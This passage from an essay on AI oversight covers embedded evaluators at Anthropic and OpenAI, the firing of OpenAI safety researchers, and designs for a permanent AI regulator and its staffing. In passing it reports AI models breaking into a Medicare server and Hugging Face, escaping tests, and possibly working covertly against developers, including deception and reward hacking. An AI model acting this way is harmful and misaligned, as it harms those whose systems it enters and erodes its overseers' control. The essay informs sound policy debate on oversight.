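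METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a confidential version of the report gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and outsiders could not have noticed this from the public version.

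### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

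Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models might work covertly against their developers. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. Both have published their conditions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

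Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The table compares the arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

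| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, "ongoing" | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each member |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | With approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | With approved researchers |
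| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

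Apollo's rule about conversations has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or exaggerate. But if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to look for evidence in any records it could access or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

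The limit on what Transluce can publish could keep more from the public. The model that entered the Medicare server was experimental, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could not tell the public. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority.

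*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit.

Several commentators think these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

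The critics are right about the first phase. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI chose credible partners and voluntarily allowed valuable work, and he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

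### The dismissed researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

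OpenAI replied that an investigation had found all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, but gave no details. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

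Nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts. A company may dismiss staff who give secrets to outsiders, including outsiders it has invited in. But if OpenAI punished Korbak for contacts that were part of the job, other employees would have good reason to avoid evaluators. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to cut ties with METR. It did not, though METR's November assignment was narrower than METR had wanted.

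### Whether this is public oversight

METR publishes its conclusions, but no public body appointed it or can replace it. The company being evaluated decides which evaluator comes in and how long it stays. If METR finds a model dangerous, it cannot make Anthropic fix or withdraw the model.

Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, and doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Such ties could lead to cultural capture. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Financial dependence seems less of a problem, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

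Evaluators depend on companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission about their Hugging Face report supports her claim. The November assessment is a weak test of METR's independence from Anthropic, because Amodei had already said publicly that AI was speeding up AI research. A better test will come when METR reaches a conclusion Anthropic dislikes.

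Gyges' verdict is too harsh if a meaningful check includes informing people who have power. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September. Unlike the Australian committee, senators could question someone from outside OpenAI whose organisation had examined the company's records. Courts can order remedies that evaluators can only recommend, and in November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

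Without such a body behind them, evaluators have to rely on publicity and the company's goodwill. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If Anthropic disagreed, METR could argue with it in public but had nobody to appeal to.

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Working inside the organisation lets both supervisors and evaluators see decisions as staff make them and question the people involved. METR also has a technical advantage over bank examiners, because its staff can do much of the work they are checking, whereas few examiners have run a bank.

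METR's reports are also more open than a bank examiner's. The public learned of examiners' unresolved findings about Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks while there is still time to act on them, and readers can judge both METR's work and the company's, at least where redactions leave enough of the reasoning.

METR lacks the authority of bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. It can safely show them even privileged legal advice, whereas Anthropic excludes such advice from what METR can publish and perhaps from what it can read. Unlike METR, examiners can also demand corrections and penalise delay, though Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors used these powers too slowly.

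METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare the two, as supervisors compare banks. But its access differs between them, and the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that a company's safeguards are worse than its rival's.

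### Six people and one company

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave important things unread, but he would still rather have them there than not.

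Whether six evaluators are enough depends on how rare misbehaviour is and whether they know where to look. Suppose each can read 50 transcripts of a model's work a day and would recognise any misbehaviour in them. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95), and the team could read it in ten working days. If only one in a million does, they would need to read about 3 million transcripts for the same chance, which would take 40 years at 250 working days a year.

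AI agents can read much faster, but the Hugging Face investigators found that the agents had poor judgment. More evaluators would help, though even 60 would need four years for the rarer problem. Searching where problems are likely is a better remedy. Franklin Miller's small group found large faults in the US nuclear war plan because it could compare the data with clear instructions and had years to do it. METR did something similar in November by focusing on how fast AI was accelerating research, though a team that spends months on one question leaves many others unexamined.

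Employees can often tell evaluators where to look, because they know which tests a team rushed and which warnings it ignored. An Anthropic engineer who suspects a problem can go directly to METR. An OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss the concern fully. After October's dismissals, some engineers will presumably decide not to approach Apollo at all.

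## Proposals for a permanent AI overseer, and how it would recruit and keep experts

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and British ministers can rewrite the remit of the UK institute. Many writers therefore want a permanent overseer. *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026), from the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, lists more than 20 papers, books, articles and bills that propose a new US regulator for AI and other digital technology, or analyse such proposals. Most designs put the experts in a government supervisor, a body that developers finance, competing private firms, or a new agency whose remit is wider than AI.

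### Government supervisors

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something close to bank supervision. A legislature would require companies to submit to supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Public servants would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. At first they would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally, which tests before public release can miss.

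Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for giving officials this much discretion: no other kind of regulation can achieve the regulatory goal, the goal must matter more than the danger of discretion, and supervision must be able to achieve it. Whether supervision of AI developers meets the third condition depends heavily on whom the government can hire.

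Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially when the companies can offer them much higher salaries. He replies that governments can offer talented people a chance to serve the public and real power over decisions. The UK institute's hiring record supports his view on recruitment. It is weaker evidence about deference, because the institute has never had to order a company to do anything, and examiners at the New York Fed deferred to bankers even though the examiners had legal powers.

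Another essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on Wills's work and argues for officials who each follow one company for a long time and get to know it well. Such an official would notice when a safety team stopped attending meetings. She would also be the most likely to grow attached to the company, so supervisors of AI companies would face the same dilemma over rotating staff as bank supervisors do.

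Wills leaves open who would pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, charges those banks fees, and an AI supervisor could likewise charge AI developers.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would house the experts outside government. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates stockbrokers. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

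The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Developers would hand these models over up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous hacking and biology skills, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. He says it could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

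The first stage would be voluntary for developers. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this with the position of Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the start.

Yoshua Bengio told Kahn (*A FINRA for AI?*, 2026) that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis would presumably reply that nobody should make a test compulsory before knowing that it works. But he does not say who would decide whether it works, and developers who dislike the results could dispute that for years. Kahn also points out that a rule about the US market would not cover a model that a foreign government built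 for its own military.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July the administration was considering a similar plan. Kahn adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would also oversee the new body.

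Trump chose the voluntary White House accord in September instead. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, the companies told officials in early December that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee would meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they were keeping the accord. Apart from the outside auditors, the accord leaves the expertise inside the companies.

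### What FINRA's accounts show

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives its expenses as $1,715.6 million, about two-thirds of it for staff. Member firms' fees pay for most of this, and taxpayers contribute nothing. In 2024 pay and benefits came to roughly $260,000 per employee, including some severance. FINRA sets salaries by comparing them with those at financial companies. Its chief executive received $3.6 million in salary and bonus in 2026, and its chief information officer $1.6 million. But FINRA admits it cannot match everything private firms offer, especially shares.

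FINRA depends on money from the industry it regulates, but its rules reduce the influence this gives firms. It has to file new fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Its reserves of about $2.3 billion would cover more than a year of spending, so firms could not quickly disable it by withholding money. Fines, which totaled $77.6 million in 2025, do not count towards the operating budget or anyone's pay, so staff have no financial reason to fine firms unfairly. Only directors who represent the public sit on the committee that sets executives' pay.

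These precautions have not satisfied FINRA's critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting, which works for law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to label risky ones that way, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

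Recent figures give Bennett's complaint mixed support. Disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total sanctions rose from $87 million to $154 million, so the average per action rose from about $158,000 to $357,000. A few very large cases could account for the increase, and even $357,000 is small for a big bank.

An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has 3,200 firms and can risk offending one of them. If six developers funded an AI body equally, each would supply a sixth of its income, and all six would know its staff personally. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give every member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency, and would place developers' staff on loan to the committees that write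 the audit rules. In response to concerns about capture, the essay argues that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, so a formal public process would be an improvement. This is partly right, but board seats would also give developers votes, which they would keep even when they failed to persuade officials.

FINRA also enforces federal statutes as well as its own standards, and the SEC supervises it under nearly a century of securities law, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help, and expects an AI version without a public agency's backing to be weaker. If the SEC supervised the AI body, it would need to add people who could judge whether the tests were any good, since its current staff specialize in securities.

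### Licensed private verifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete to check developers. Joining one would be voluntary, but a developer that met its chosen body's standards would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misused its model.

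Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that companies would be reluctant to show it commercial secrets. A neutral private body could collect safety information that antitrust law discourages rival developers from exchanging directly. He expects private money to fund these bodies. A body can withdraw a developer's certificate, but its power to compel is weak because the developer can also leave.

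The liability shield fits some dangers better than others. Ball says a company should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal look more like that kind of escape than like customer misuse. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits over escaped models would therefore have less reason to join.

American lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, which goes further than Ball's voluntary scheme. California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. California's earlier law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The draft Great American AI Act would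 have the federal testing centre license private auditors.

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict of interest. Outlining the proposal in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, Ball replied that the government would audit the private bodies regularly and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. That would deter a verifier only if officials could recognise a bad audit, so this design also requires expertise within government.

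A field experiment in India suggests a more direct remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether a model is deceptive, so checking an AI audit would take more skill. But a legislature could copy random assignment and central payment without AI expertise. California's designation system will help less if developers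 can still pick their preferred organisation.

### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a permanent agency with broad powers over the technology industry. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and encourage competition. They argue that the government has spent decades stretching old laws to fit new technology. The use of an export law to halt an AI model is a recent example. They compare the resulting patchwork to badly documented software that gets harder to change with every quick fix. Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on cloud companies, app stores and data that the United States has never regulated properly, so an overseer that covered only frontier models would miss part of the problem.

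The agency would have its own expertise and could compel companies directly. Congress would have to decide how to fund it and whether one director or a commission should run it. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) treats this and the risk of capture as open research questions. Congress has traditionally protected members of some commissions from being fired without cause, but legal challenges have put that protection in doubt. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so the new agency would have to win more of its arguments in court.

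In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) objects that the White House would control such a regulator. He prefers independent standard-setters and auditors, who would build on companies' existing safety systems. The recent history of the federal testing centre partly supports his concern. Ramzanali and Lenhart would answer that auditors need laws to apply and somebody to enforce them. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who said self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one.

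A broad remit also has a drawback. An agency responsible for privacy, competition and AI safety would need lawyers and economists as well as people who can test models, and the testers might be a small minority with little say over the budget. The EU's AI Office already has a similar problem.

### What public bodies can pay

All of these designs need experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The table compares public and private salaries. The FINRA figures come from its own accounts, and the OpenAI figure comes from a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report.

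| Employer | Pay |
|---|---|
| US civil service, top of the main pay scale, 2026 | About $197,000 |
| EU AI Office, advertised jobs, 2025 | About $55,000 to $120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical jobs, 2025 | About £65,000 to £145,000 |
| FINRA, average cost of an employee, 2024 | About $260,000, including benefits |
| OpenAI, average stock award per employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million, on top of salary |

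The average OpenAI stock award is more than seven times the highest ordinary civil-service salary. No government is likely to match it, but a public body could close part of the gap fairly cheaply. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 3% of what FINRA spends. But that is also five times the annual appropriation of the US testing centre, so the obstacle is partly political, since legislators usually dislike paying officials more than they earn themselves.

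Congress has made exceptions to federal pay and hiring rules before. A 1989 law let the federal banking agencies set their own pay scales, and the SEC later received similar freedom. Other authorities let agencies skip parts of the normal hiring process or pay above the usual ceiling for a few critical posts. The EU's AI Office has found that hiring speed can matter as much as pay.

### Loans, fellowships, fees and computers

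Special hiring authorities help the government recruit experts but not necessarily keep them. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists in a hiring drive that began in late 2023. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many federal workers who were still on probation, reportedly including some of these recruits. That December it announced the US Tech Force, which planned to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Two years is enough to build a testing tool, but an official who leaves then will have followed a developer through only a few generations of models.

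Secondments are even quicker. The 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow staff from universities, states and some non-profits, usually for up to two years. The 250 supervisors and examiners whom other districts lent to Dallas in 1986 show that borrowed staff can be effective within weeks, but they came from other public bodies. An engineer on loan from OpenAI knows more about frontier models than almost any official, but will soon depend on OpenAI for promotion. An agency could let her explain how companies train models while keeping her out of decisions about OpenAI and its rivals.

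Fellowships bring in people paid by outside organizations. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service were working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The institute's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with strong views on AI risk. Nobody showed that the fellows had acted improperly, but an office that relies on externally funded fellows lets their funders choose which kinds of expertise it gets.

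Charging companies fees gives an overseer steadier income than annual appropriations, but the companies may get concessions in return. Since 1992 US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines, and the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. An AI overseer with a fixed 30 days to review each model could face the same deadline pressure, so the law should let it extend the period when a test gives a worrying result.

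An overseer has to fund computers for its testers as well as salaries. Running 1,000 AI chips for a year would cost about $26 million at an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, more than two and a half times the US centre's annual appropriation. Access to computers also helps recruitment, because researchers who cannot run experiments soon fall behind their field.

Cooling-off rules, which make officials wait before they join a company they oversaw, are harder to judge. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. But Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired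 them. Which effect dominates in AI probably depends on what developers look for in recruits, since officials have a reason to find many flaws if developers want people who can find them.

A one-year ban could cost an AI specialist over a million dollars, so it also discourages people from joining the overseer. The overseer could pay her a salary during the ban. It could also apply the ban only to companies whose models she had evaluated, and leave her free to work for a university or another public body.

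### Why officials bother to learn

Higher pay attracts skilled people, but it does not necessarily make them study the organisation they oversee. The US political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty analyse this problem in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, officials decide whether to acquire expertise, which takes effort and is useful mainly in their present job. Officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about pay and avoiding effort. The legislature decides how much discretion to give them.

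A slacker does not acquire expertise, because her salary is the same whether or not she learns anything. A zealot acquires it if she expects to use it, which requires both job security and discretion over decisions. The legislature grants discretion only when it expects to gain more from the official's knowledge than it loses from her different views about policy. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature cannot have wholly neutral experts, because only people with views of their own bother to become expert.

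A simplified version, not in their notation, shows the size of the effect. Suppose learning costs an official *C* once, and each year in which she can use her knowledge is worth *v* to her. Let *s* be the chance, each year, that she keeps both her job and her discretion for another year. The expected benefit is *v* + *vs* + *vs*² + …, which equals *v* / (1 − *s*), so she learns if

*v* / (1 − *s*) > *C*.

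Let *v* be 1 and *C* be 5. If *s* is 0.9, the benefit is 10, which exceeds *C*, so she learns. If ministers reorganise the agency or overrule its staff so often that *s* is 0.5, the benefit is only 2 and she does not learn. Her salary is not in the condition because she receives it whether or not she learns. A higher salary can still matter indirectly by making her less likely to leave, which raises *s*.

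Gailmard and Patty's assumptions fit AI only partly. Skill in testing models pays well outside government, so even a slacker has a reason to acquire it and then resign. Knowledge of how one developer trains its models, or of how to write an order that survives in court, is closer to the expertise they had in mind, though the developer might pay well for it. An agency can also reward learning directly, as bank supervisors do when they commission examiners who pass a test. An AI agency could do the same, but someone would first have to work out what the test should cover.

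Some evidence suggests that discretion over policy helps agencies keep and develop experts. Using a survey of US federal executives, *Politicization and Expertise* (Richardson, 2019) found that career officials with less influence over policy were more likely to plan to leave and less inclined to invest in their expertise. This pattern could also arise if weak agencies attract less committed people.

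Applied to the four designs, the model gives these predictions.

| Design | Chance to use knowledge for years | Discretion | Likely expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Good if a statute protects the job; rotation shortens it | Wide, unless managers hesitate to act on findings | Deep knowledge of particular developers |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on the board and members' fees | Small while testing is voluntary | Strong general skills, with frequent moves to developers |
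| Private verifiers | Lasts as long as the licence and the clients | Moderate, since they write their own standards | Skills that many clients will buy |
| New agency | Depends on protection from each new president | Wide, but subject to the courts | Deep in law and policy; in AI only if the testers have influence |

None of them guarantees job security. FINRA shrank from about 4,200 employees to 3,700 during 2025, partly by paying people to leave. The model is also a reason to question screening out recruits with strong opinions about AI. An agency that excludes everyone with such opinions, or with ties to a developer, as Collin Burns had, may be left mostly with people who have little reason to learn.

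### The Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators need expertise of their own because they have to define the overseer's powers and judge whether it uses them well. The US Congress once had a body for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and which began work in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, controlled the office. By the 1990s it had a permanent staff of about 140 and a budget of a little over $20 million a year. It produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects from acid rain to computer security.

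Committee leaders usually asked for a study, and OTA's board decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then assembled a panel of outside specialists and interested groups, who criticised drafts but did not control the conclusions. The report set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one. This process gave members of Congress something like second-hand interactional expertise, because OTA's staff could question engineers and explain to a senator which of the engineers' disagreements mattered.

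OTA was willing to publish work that powerful people disliked. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Carter judged a perfect or near-perfect defence too unlikely to guide national policy. Pentagon officials wanted OTA to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported it and OTA refused.

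Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, including that of Congress itself, and OTA closed in September 1995. Critics said that its reports were slow, that other agencies could do the work, and that it leaned towards the Democrats. The last charge is the least convincing, since OTA's board was evenly split between the parties and some Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save it. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that OTA had survived by staying neutral and serving many committees. That neutrality earned it wide respect but left it with few members who would fight for it when leaders wanted a visible saving.

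The complaint about speed matters more for AI. A large OTA study often took about two years from request to publication. The UK institute estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold over two years. A modern OTA would need to publish short updates and keep specialists available to answer members' questions within days.

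Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that created it, so a line in a spending bill could reopen it. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. It took over part of OTA's work, but by then most of the experts OTA had trained had found other jobs.
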